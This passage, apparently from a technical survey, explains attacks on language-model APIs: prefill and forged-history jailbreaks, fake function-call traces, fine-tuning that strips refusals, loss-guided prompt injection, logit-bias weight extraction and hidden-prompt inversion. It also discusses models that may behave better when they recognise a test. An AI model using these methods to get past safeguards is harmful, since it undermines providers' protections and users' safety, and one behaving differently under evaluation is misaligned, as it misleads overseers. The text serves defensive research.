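DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92. The judge is therefore accurate enough to trust a jump from 19% to 65%, but not to rank 97% against 99%. Gemini's API filters were off, the default for that model family, so the results in its column are for the model with little protection around it.

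### Why injected reasoning failed without a prefix

Brůna and colleagues attribute the zeros to where the injected text stopped. The plan ended with a complete sentence. Many tokens are plausible after a full stop, including those that safety training made likely, so the model could still begin a refusal. Far fewer are plausible after a phrase that breaks off before its object, and most of the likely continuations comply with the request.

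This explanation fits what Qi and colleagues found about opening tokens, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Every injected plan was complete, while the prefixes were left open, so the test can't separate the effect of where the attacker wrote from the effect of how the text ended. A plan cut off mid-sentence would have helped separate the two. Brůna and colleagues leave further tests of the explanation to future work.

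The table also contains less evidence about real reasoning fields than it appears to. Only the DeepSeek column reports the effect of editing the model's actual reasoning field. Gemini and Claude had no editable reasoning field, so the researchers wrote an imitation reasoning block at the start of the visible answer.

DeepSeek resisted plain prefixes better than Gemini, possibly because its reasoning sometimes led it back to refusing, as the researchers suggest. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm that explanation.

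Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, found much lower success rates, from 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, among the seven models that accepted the prefills. These rates are averages over 14 variants of the attack, many of which rarely worked on a given model, and the tests asked for malicious code and hidden system instructions instead of using AdvBench. One of the successes shown is a one-line script that opens a pop-up, a standard classroom demonstration. The two sets of percentages therefore can't be compared directly, but both show large differences between models.

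### Invented tools and their results

Function calling lets an attacker write more of the model's input. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested an attack called Simulated Moderation Traces (SMT) on six commercial models from five providers. The attacker defines functions that don't exist and supplies their results, so that a refusal appears in the conversation history as a technical fault. The model returns the harmful text as an argument of a function call.

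The attack depends partly on how language models handle missing arguments. An ordinary program gets an error if it calls a function without a required argument, but a language model uses context to fill it in. If the weather function requires a unit and the traveller hasn't named one, the model will probably fill in Celsius. An attacker who writes the function definitions supplies both the required field and the context that suggests its contents.

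The main cause is that text from different sources ends up in one sequence. Liu and colleagues examined this in Qwen3.5-9B, a model they could run themselves. Its template places the caller's function definitions in the system message, next to the safety rules. An untrusted customer's text therefore appears in the position the model has learned to associate with the highest authority. They caution that other companies may assemble their models' input differently. In gpt-oss, for example, function definitions go into the lower-ranking developer message.

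SMT succeeded on 99.7% of the 50 requests in SafeBench-Tiny and 98.3% of the 100 in JailbreakBench, averaged over the six models, and needed fewer than 1.5 queries per request on average. The best prompt-only attack, which rewrites requests in classical Chinese, succeeded on 94.0% and 85.5% respectively, but needed about 8 and 13 queries. On most models, SMT's advantage was mainly that it needed fewer queries. On GPT-5.4, it also succeeded far more often, on 99% of JailbreakBench requests compared with 36% for the prompt-only attack.

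Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with parts removed. On SafeBench-Tiny, it succeeded 99.7% of the time with both function calling and the forged history, 92.0% with function calling but no forged history, 70.0% with the forged history in a plain conversation, and 42.0% with neither. The request was framed the same way throughout, so the wording explains some of the success but far from all of it.

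An answer counted as a success if an AI judge scored it at least 60 out of 100 for harm. The attack kept trying until the same judge scored an answer that high, which can favour answers the judge overrates. However, three people who scored the Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers on SafeBench-Tiny found almost the same success rate, 97% against the judge's 98%. The threshold matters more, because the success rate dropped sharply when the researchers required the full 100 points.

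### FCGuard

Common defences did little against SMT. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety reminder in the system prompt lowered SMT's success rate from 98% to 82%, and combining the reminder with three other measures lowered it to 78%.

Liu and colleagues then tried a more specific instruction, Function-Calling Guard (FCGuard). It tells the model to examine the conversation history, function definitions and tool results for hidden harmful intent, and to refuse requests disguised as simulations, diagnostics or authorised tasks. The table shows its effect on SafeBench-Tiny and the results of the same attack in a plain conversation.

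| Model | SMT | Same attack without function calling | SMT with FCGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of why a test must include function calling. The attack never succeeded in plain conversation but almost always succeeded when the same material arrived through functions. FCGuard brought the success rate back to zero, but the general reminder did not. The model could evidently recognise the attack once it was instructed where to look.

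FCGuard worked best on the models that had better resisted the plain-conversation version. It left GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V4 Flash almost as vulnerable as before. It also relies on the model under attack to do the checking, and the researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to it. They warn that stricter inspection can interfere with harmless requests. The provider would have to add the instruction, because an attacker with an API account writes the developer's part of the request and could leave it out.

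### Providers that refuse prefills

The simplest fix is for the API to stop continuing answers that callers have started, known as prefills. OpenAI's two main text-generation endpoints ignore a prefill and generate a new answer, according to Brůna and colleagues. OpenAI staff have given safety as the reason. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, one wrote that prefill is so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Ted Sanders of OpenAI made the same point on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and urged Anthropic to disable the feature too. Someone apparently from Anthropic replied in defence of allowing it, saying that the company's Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails outside the model, were robust to prefills.

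Do reports that Anthropic later removed the feature, starting with Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that prefilling an answer or forcing a tool call returns an error on both models. A forced tool call requires the model to call a function and prevents it from replying in words, much as an enforced schema does. The restriction on forced calls began in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

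The release note entries announcing these restrictions for the Fable and Mythos models give no safety reason for either. There may be a technical reason, since according to Anthropic's older guide, prefilling did not work with extended thinking, which is always on in these models. In the notes, Anthropic recommends that developers who forced tool calls to get valid arguments switch to structured outputs or strict tool use, which enforces the function's schema.

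Removing prefill from one endpoint may leave it available through another. Google's own endpoint for Gemini 3 had stopped accepting prefills, but a second endpoint, which imitates OpenAI's request format for developers switching from OpenAI, still accepted them. Brůna and colleagues used the second endpoint to get the Gemini results above, and reported the weakness to the affected providers on 20 May 2026. Similarly, Do found that Amazon's Bedrock service rejected any request that ended with an assistant message, while Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three popular programs for running open models, accept such requests by default.

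Even if an API blocks all prefills, attackers can still forge earlier turns, because developers need to send conversation history. Claude Fable 5.2 has a partial check. The API returns an error if a program sends encrypted reasoning back after changing the earlier conversation. But Anthropic's error message lists removing the reasoning block as one way to fix the error, and the check can't detect an invented history that contains no reasoning blocks.

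### Training models to recover

Training can protect a model on every endpoint, including copies that people run themselves. Qi and colleagues found that safety training lacked examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then stops. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on such examples, it resisted prefills much better.

Prefill attacks had low success rates against Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a commercial model can resist them too. Its API accepted the prefills in the September study, so a block on the endpoint can't explain the low rates. Brůna and colleagues point out that Anthropic says it evaluates susceptibility to prefills. But they don't know how Anthropic trained the model, and a filter outside the model may have contributed.

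### Models that notice altered history

A model might also notice that someone else wrote part of its side of the conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this prefill awareness and measure detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly identifies text as not its own. Resistance means that its answer moves away from what the inserted text was leading towards, whether or not it identifies the text as foreign.

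Wang and colleagues tested models on 1,527 trivial choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters, rather than with harmful prefills, which a model might reject only because they're harmful. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn.

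Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the eight models in the main test. It detected 35% of the altered reasoning and never flagged genuine text, for a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and genuine text) of 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It returned to its original preference in 48.6% of these cases. Forged earlier turns were the hardest of the three for the model to notice, with only about 9% detected, and APIs that have removed prefill still accept them.

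Models that more often detected the inserted text were hardly more likely to resist it (correlation 0.08). When the text was inserted at the start of its answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but still followed it in 28% of all cases. When earlier turns were forged, it more often returned to its own preference without reporting anything wrong.

A change of writing style mainly affected whether Anthropic's models detected inserted text, while their resistance to it depended on whether the text contradicted their usual preference. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by imitating the model's style, and Wang and colleagues found that imitating a model's own answers did reduce detection.

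Models detected more tampering when asked more directly, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning in the most favourable version of the test. Warning models about possible prefills increased both detection and resistance, but it also led them to disown more of the text they had written themselves. Unless asked, models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced one of their turns; only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes did.

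Prefill awareness also complicates safety testing, because evaluators use prefills themselves. Some tests give a model a transcript in which it has apparently begun to misbehave, and measure whether it continues. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such transcripts, it denied writing the earlier messages 88% of the time. A model that recognises the set-up may behave better in the test than it would after misbehaviour of its own. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of real misbehaviour by the same model to use as a control for the 88% figure.

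On ordinary programming transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some apparent detection came from flaws in the test material. The testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that the messages were not its own. Detection rates changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

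## Attacks through fine-tuning services

Unlike forged histories and hostile schemas, fine-tuning changes the model itself. A fine-tuning service lets customers train a model further on examples they supply. Researchers have used these services to remove a model's refusals and to measure how close a prompt comes to producing a chosen answer.

### What the service accepts and returns

The travel site's developer would upload a file of sample conversations, each with a question about the weather and the answer the assistant should give. The developer may also set the number of passes through the file, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each change) and the learning rate (how large each change is). The provider trains a private copy of the model, and the site can then send it ordinary requests. The provider also reports loss values during training, which show how it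 is going.

The loss measures how improbable the desired answer is under the model. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y1 to yn, it is

loss = −[log P(y1 | x) + log P(y2 | x, y1) + … + log P(yn | x, y1 … yn−1)]

In the earlier four-token example, the one-word answer "Sunny" has a loss of 1.44, and the likelier "Sorry" has a loss of 0.44. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to lower the loss on the customer's examples.

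*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes two common safeguards. Providers screen the uploaded examples and run guardrails on the fine-tuned model's conversations. OpenAI, for instance, rejects a file if too many of the examples violate its usage policies.

### Why a small update can undo refusals

Suppose the developer wants the model to answer instead of apologizing, and uploads an example in which the answer about Tokyo in 2090 begins with "Sunny". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that training changes the four logits directly. One step then raises the logit of the wanted token by 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and lowers every other logit by its token's probability. The learning rate, here 1, multiplies these changes.

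| First token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 64.4% | −0.64 | 35.3% |
| Sunny | 23.7% | +0.76 | 53.1% |
| Rain | 8.7% | −0.09 | 8.3% |
| { | 3.2% | −0.03 | 3.2% |

Training on a single example has made "Sunny" the most likely token. A real service changes the model's weights, and in much smaller steps. Because the same weights produce the first token of every answer, training on one set of questions can make "Sorry" a less likely first token for others, including requests the model should refuse.

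This matters because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, measured how much depends on them. They split the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harmful) = P(refusal) · P(harmful | refusal) + P(no refusal) · P(harmful | no refusal)

Here an answer counts as a refusal if it opens by declining the request. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B refused 90.7% of a standard set of harmful requests. When the researchers forced it to open its answers some other way, 87% of them were harmful. Safety training had made the opening safe but had done little to make the rest of the answer safe.

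As a defense, Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how far fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of the first few tokens. Providers could apply this limit themselves, since they control the training procedure. The researchers call it an initial step and warn that attackers may adapt to it.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The early attacks trained models on harmful examples. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from about 7% to 94.9%, with little loss of performance on standard benchmarks. Pelrine and colleagues reported that OpenAI's filter was soon rejecting the 340 training examples from that study, so they looked for data that would pass.

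Pelrine and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4 on as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones could remove core safeguards. The 15 harmful examples, mixed with 2,269 harmless ones, made the model produce misinformation about one politician. The 100 benign examples weakened its refusals in general, raising the share of fully harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 71.2%.

A different benign set, ten times as large, raised that share only to 1.3%, so the effect depends heavily on which harmless examples the customer uses. The results also depend on how the model is tested. One of the researchers' fine-tuned models gave fully harmful answers to 3.5% of plain requests, but to 80.8% when each request was followed by the start of a compliant answer, much like a prefill. A provider that tested this model with plain requests would have thought it nearly safe.

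### Harmless-looking training data

Later attacks used data that a filter has no good reason to reject. Kazdan and colleagues found that most of these attacks worked by removing the refusal from the start of the answer. They then built an attack that left the refusal in place. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training data | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without a refusal | Harmful overall |
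|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 8.7% |
| Harmless, earlier attack | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 56.0% |
| Harmless, new attack | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| Openly harmful | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

The columns don't combine exactly as in the formula because the researchers measured the two conditional rates by forcing the opening of each answer, but the pattern is still clear. The models trained on the two harmless data sets each gave harmful answers 56% of the time, though the second model still began most of its answers by refusing.

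This difference determines which defence works. Kazdan and colleagues had the original model write the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model write the rest. On small Llama and Gemma models, this cut the success rates of two earlier attacks from 37–73% to 10–17%, but the new attack still succeeded 29–60% of the time.

The attack also worked on commercial services. Training on 1,000 examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty. After the earlier harmless-data attacks, GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 1.3% and 6% of the time, less often than with no attack. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly, which would mean that their own attack got past that moderation.

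In *Attack via Overfitting* (October 2025), Xie, Song and Luo reduced the fine-tuning data to ten benign question-and-answer pairs. Their attack succeeded 94.8% of the time on average across ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, compared with 97.3% for openly harmful data. A moderation model they instructed to look for implicit harm gave the ten pairs its lowest harm score.

Researchers disagree more about the effects of data that nobody designed as an attack. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 52,000 ordinary examples as a control, and it gave harmful answers to 39.6% of requests. Kazdan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 ordinary examples and found a rate of 4.3%, below that of the original model. The two groups used different data, requests and judging instructions, so the gap may have several causes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences under the same conditions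 in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that the results depended strongly on the model. They also found that benign examples alone could compromise a safety-trained model, and that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks made at another.

### What a check on single items cannot detect

If filters miss harmless-looking data, a provider might build a better filter. Davies and colleagues argue that this can't succeed as long as the filter judges each item separately. They call such a check "pointwise": it receives one training example or one later exchange, and has no access to the others. The argument runs as follows:

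1. A pointwise check raises an alarm only if it rejects at least one item.
2. Suppose every training example and every later exchange in an attack is acceptable on its own, so that the check would have to accept it from an honest customer.
3. Then the check never raises an alarm, unless it also rejects honest customers' items.

This much is nearly true by definition. The real question is whether an attack can meet the supposition in the second step and still do harm. Davies and colleagues show that it can under two conditions:

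- The provider accepts some requests that contain harmful text because the task itself is harmless, such as translating or classifying the text.
- The model's answers vary in ordinary ways, and the same variations recur across many questions.

The first condition lets a harmful question reach the model inside an acceptable request, and the second lets the model send information back through its choice between ordinary wordings. Similarly, someone who overhears "hello" one day and "good morning" the next can't tell whether the speakers have agreed on a meaning for each, because they would have made that agreement elsewhere and neither greeting contains it.

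Both conditions are realistic. Under OpenAI's published rules at the time, its models should translate, summarise or classify content on request, provided they added no significant new information. A provider that banned harmful text altogether would lose customers who use models to moderate forums.

Davies and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using multiple-choice questions on prohibited subjects. Both versions answered 98.4% of the questions about homemade explosives correctly. The researchers then added two monitors based on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, one to detect violations of OpenAI's rules and the other to detect anything unusual. The two versions still scored 96.7% and 82.0%, while two older attacks that hid their messages in codes fell to 34.4% and 16.4%. The test had only 61 questions, so each counts for 1.6 percentage points.

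A choice among four options reveals far less than a set of written instructions. Davies and colleagues outline how the attack might extend to free text, but they didn't test this and don't consider it the most practical attack. Their experiments show that the gap in pointwise checks is real, but not that someone could easily use it to get a long, dangerous answer.

The argument also doesn't rule out other checks, such as comparing many examples with one another or examining the finished model. Davies and colleagues expect comparing examples to be difficult, because data sets are large and an attacker can spread a pattern more thinly, but they didn't test a detector of this kind. When harmful text appeared only in later requests and not in the training data, the attack still answered between 69% and 98% of questions correctly before monitoring.

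### Auditing the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that examines both the training data and the fine-tuned model before the provider releases the model. The agent could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a standard set of harmful requests, adapt those requests to a suspected attack, and write and run Python code. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

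The researchers used eight adversarial and five benign models, all trained through OpenAI's service, and audited each model 20 times with every configuration of tools. The table shows how often the auditor flagged the adversarial models, first at a threshold that produced no false alarms and then at one that allowed a 1% false alarm rate.

| What the auditor could use | Detected, no false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms |
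|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and both models, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The first row shows why providers can't rely on a standard safety test. Many of the adversarial models behaved well unless a request took the form they had been trained to recognise, and the auditor could find that form only by reading the training data. In one case, it worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the fine-tuned and original models a harmful question. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful reply, while the original gave a confused one.

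The main result, a detection rate of 56.2%, rests on a small sample of benign models. The researchers audited five of them 20 times each, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. When they allowed none, detection with all tools fell to 6.2%. The reviewed audits are more convincing because their result hardly changes between the two false-alarm limits.

Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. The benign set included difficult cases, such as a model trained on Kashmiri text that occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The auditor noticed these failures, but flagging the model counted as a false alarm because the customer had meant no harm. Egler and colleagues also point out that a capable auditor can jailbreak an ordinary model and then blame the fine-tuning.

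Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of which are attacks. At the rates in the table, the auditor would flag about six of the attacks and 100 legitimate jobs. A person would have to review the flagged jobs, or the provider would have to reject paying customers on weak evidence.

The eight attacks included the one by Kazdan and colleagues but not those by Davies and colleagues. The study therefore shows that examining a whole fine-tuning job can detect attacks that content filters miss, but leaves open whether it would detect the attack that pointwise checks can't detect. The auditor could in principle find a pattern across examples, but it would have to infer what the pattern meant, and the attack that trained a model on apparently meaningless number sequences had the lowest detection rate of the eight.

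### Loss as a measuring instrument

Attackers can also exploit a fine-tuning service without needing a fine-tuned model. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the loss that the service reports to strengthen prompt injections against Google's closed Gemini models. An outsider can prepare the injected text with an ordinary developer account.

The owner of the tampered weather feed wants the assistant to recommend an umbrella shop, and wants to know how likely a given wording is to work. The owner can submit a training example with the whole prompt, including the planted text, as the input and the recommendation as the desired answer. The loss then measures how improbable that recommendation is, so a lower loss means a stronger injection. Training would normally change the model during the measurement, but a learning rate close to zero keeps it practically the same.

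Log-probabilities, which can also leak parts of a model's weights, would provide this signal more directly, but the Gemini API didn't return them. Labunets and colleagues compared the loss with average log-probabilities from another Google service and found that the two matched closely for long answers. The loss was noisier for short answers, but the candidate with the lowest loss was still usually among the better ones.

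The search begins with an injected instruction in plain English, surrounded by filler tokens. It tries many small changes to the filler, keeps the version with the lowest loss and repeats. Google's service shuffled the examples before training, which should have hidden which loss belonged to which version. But it used the same order for every file of the same length, and the researchers recovered most of that order.

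The researchers tested 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an attack failed if the answer revealed an attempt to override the user's question. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Method | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
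| Search guided by the loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Time per injection, guided by the loss | 15 hours | 60 hours |

The second row is the fairer baseline because the researchers counted the best version of each injection found during the search, so some of the gain comes from making many attempts. Using the loss to guide the search added about 21 percentage points over that baseline on both models. When the researchers tried the finished injections on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the guided versions did little better than the random ones and both succeeded more than 80% of the time, so random filler was apparently enough to weaken that model.

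Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs. Google didn't charge for them at the time, so the whole set of experiments cost less than $10, all of it for ordinary requests. The slow part was waiting for the jobs to finish, but an attacker with several accounts could run them in parallel.

Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google set a much higher minimum learning rate and a minimum batch size of four, so that a reported loss no longer reflects a single input to an unchanged model. OpenAI had begun enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers didn't know why.

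These limits also hinder honest developers. Small learning rates often make training more stable, and the best setting depends on the size of the data set. Hiding the loss altogether would remove the signal attackers use, but developers need the loss to see whether training is working. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubt that restricting the controls is a general solution. Google's change does seem to block the attack as they carried it out, but they didn't measure how much it hinders honest developers.

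### Which services remain

Most of these studies used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is closing to self-serve customers. Its list of planned shutdowns, *Deprecations*, gives three dates for the closure.

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
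| 6 January 2027 | All remaining self-serve customers |

The notice gives no reason for the closure. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so the closure doesn't remove any that an attacker has already trained. Many of these models may stop running soon. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will leave the API on 14 January 2027.

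Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, offered to continue fine-tuning GPT-4o for customers who had started by 31 March 2026. It promised to keep training available until at least the end of September and to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027. In April 2025, Labunets and colleagues also listed services for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform and for Claude through Amazon. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider screens the data.

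Rivasseau (2026) found in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that related attacks can also work on several newer commercial models without a provider's fine-tuning service.

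## Recovering weights and hidden prompts from token probabilities

Token probabilities contain much more information than the loss values from a fine-tuning service. Researchers have used these probabilities to recover one layer of a commercial model's weights and to reconstruct prompts hidden from the user.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

At each step, a model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, its hidden vector. The last layer turns this vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

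z = W · g

Here g is the hidden vector, z is the list of logits, and W is a matrix with one row per token and h columns, where h is the model's width. The width is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an outsider can use this difference in size to work out h, and then most of the information in W.

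Suppose the weather assistant's model has a width of 2 and knows only four tokens.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (1, 1) | Prompt B, g = (2, 0) | Prompt C, g = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sunny | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Rain | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| { | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

For prompt A, the logit of "Sorry" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. An attacker sees only the logits, but can notice that column C is twice column A minus column B. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of columns A and B, because every hidden vector is a combination of (1, 1) and (2, 0). The rank of the matrix is the number of columns needed to build all the others. It can't be larger than h, and with more than h varied prompts it almost always equals h.

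Computers round the logits, so no column is ever an exact combination of the others. Attackers instead look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in perpendicular directions. The singular values of the three columns above are 6.48, 4.47 and 0. If rounding changed the last logit for "Rain" from 2 to 2.01, the third value would rise to about 0.004, and counting the values above zero would give a width of 3 instead of 2. But the third value would still be over a thousand times smaller than the second, so attackers can find the width by counting the values before this large drop.

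Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of sizeable singular values grew with each new prompt until it levelled off at 2,048. Their estimates were within 1 of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

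### Why W stays partly ambiguous

The calculation that yields the singular values also yields W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. G stays unknown because different weights can produce the same logits. If we double the first column of W in the example and halve the first number in every hidden vector, the logit of "Sorry" for prompt A becomes 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, which is still 3. All the other logits also stay the same, so an attacker cannot tell the two versions of the model apart by querying them. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity prevents an attacker from recovering the exact W of an ordinary language model from its outputs.

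### Filling in the missing probabilities with logit bias

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias, a setting that let callers add a number of their choice to a token's logit before sampling. A caller could use this to bring any token into the top five.

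Suppose the weather assistant's API returns only the top two log-probabilities, and the attacker wants to know about "{" on prompt A. Adding 4 to its logit makes it the most likely token, and the response lists "{" at −0.44 and "Sorry" at −1.44. Their biased logits therefore also differ by 1. Removing the bias of 4 leaves −3, the true difference between the two tokens. In general,

z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

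where R is a reference token, y is a reported log-probability and B is the bias. With five log-probabilities per response, each query measures four new tokens against the reference. To find the width, the attacker needs to do this for slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
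| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for these tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. Their headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo is for the instruct version, and extracting the layer from the chat version would have cost about four times as much. Allowing for the unknown G, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix in the tests on open models.

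The attack recovers only the model's last layer. In LLaMA 7B, the equivalent layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion-parameter version it holds 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers underneath, because those layers involve nonlinear steps that this algebra can't undo. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. However, it reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, and a variant of the attack showed which of two common normalisation methods ada and babbage used. The researchers left open whether such attacks add much to the threat of copying a model by training another on its answers.

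### Extraction when the API returns only text

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. But a caller can still estimate the difference between two logits from which token the model chooses. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit after the bias is added. On prompt A, adding 2.9 to the logit for "{" still produces "Sorry", while adding 3.1 produces "{", so the two logits differ by about 3. Each further query can halve the range of possible differences.

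The researchers' best version of this search adjusted many tokens at once and needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned log-probabilities. Hiding the effect of the bias therefore doesn't prevent extraction, but makes it take about 15 times as many queries.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that the chosen tokens can reveal more than the probabilities. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) produce identical probabilities. Suppose a caller adds 2 to the first logit in each pair, and 4 plus a tiny amount to the second. The first pair becomes 32 and a number just above 32, where the server's number format is too coarse to store the tiny amount, so the two tokens tie. The second pair becomes 31.875 and a number just above it. The format's spacing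 is half as wide below 32, so the tiny amount is not rounded away and the second token has the higher logit. If the server breaks ties in favour of the first token, the caller can distinguish the two pairs by which token is chosen.

By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong recovered the exact values of two logits for each of 128 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B. They did this on three common serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, using about 119 calls per prompt on average. In a separate test, they extracted the whole last layer of TinyStories-260K, a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to an unknown G. Recovering these 32,768 weights took about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 prompts, or nearly 1.4 million in total. More than 98% of these choices were used to measure ordinary differences between logits, which Carlini and colleagues could already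 do.

Chen and Gong ran all the servers themselves, and the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters. They found that the last digits of the logits can change with the number of requests the server processes together. A customer of a commercial service can't control that number, so exact recovery would probably be harder there.

They propose subtracting the largest logit from all the logits before adding the bias. Both pairs in the example then become (0, −2), and a caller can't use any bias to tell them apart. In their tests, the change didn't affect which tokens the models chose. But it hides only the constant shared by all the logits. A caller can still measure the differences between logits, which are enough for the original attack.

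### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

The travel site's developer may want to keep the assistant's instructions secret. The model's probabilities depend on those instructions and so contain clues to their wording. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from these clues. They named the method PILS, for prompt inversion from logprob sequences.

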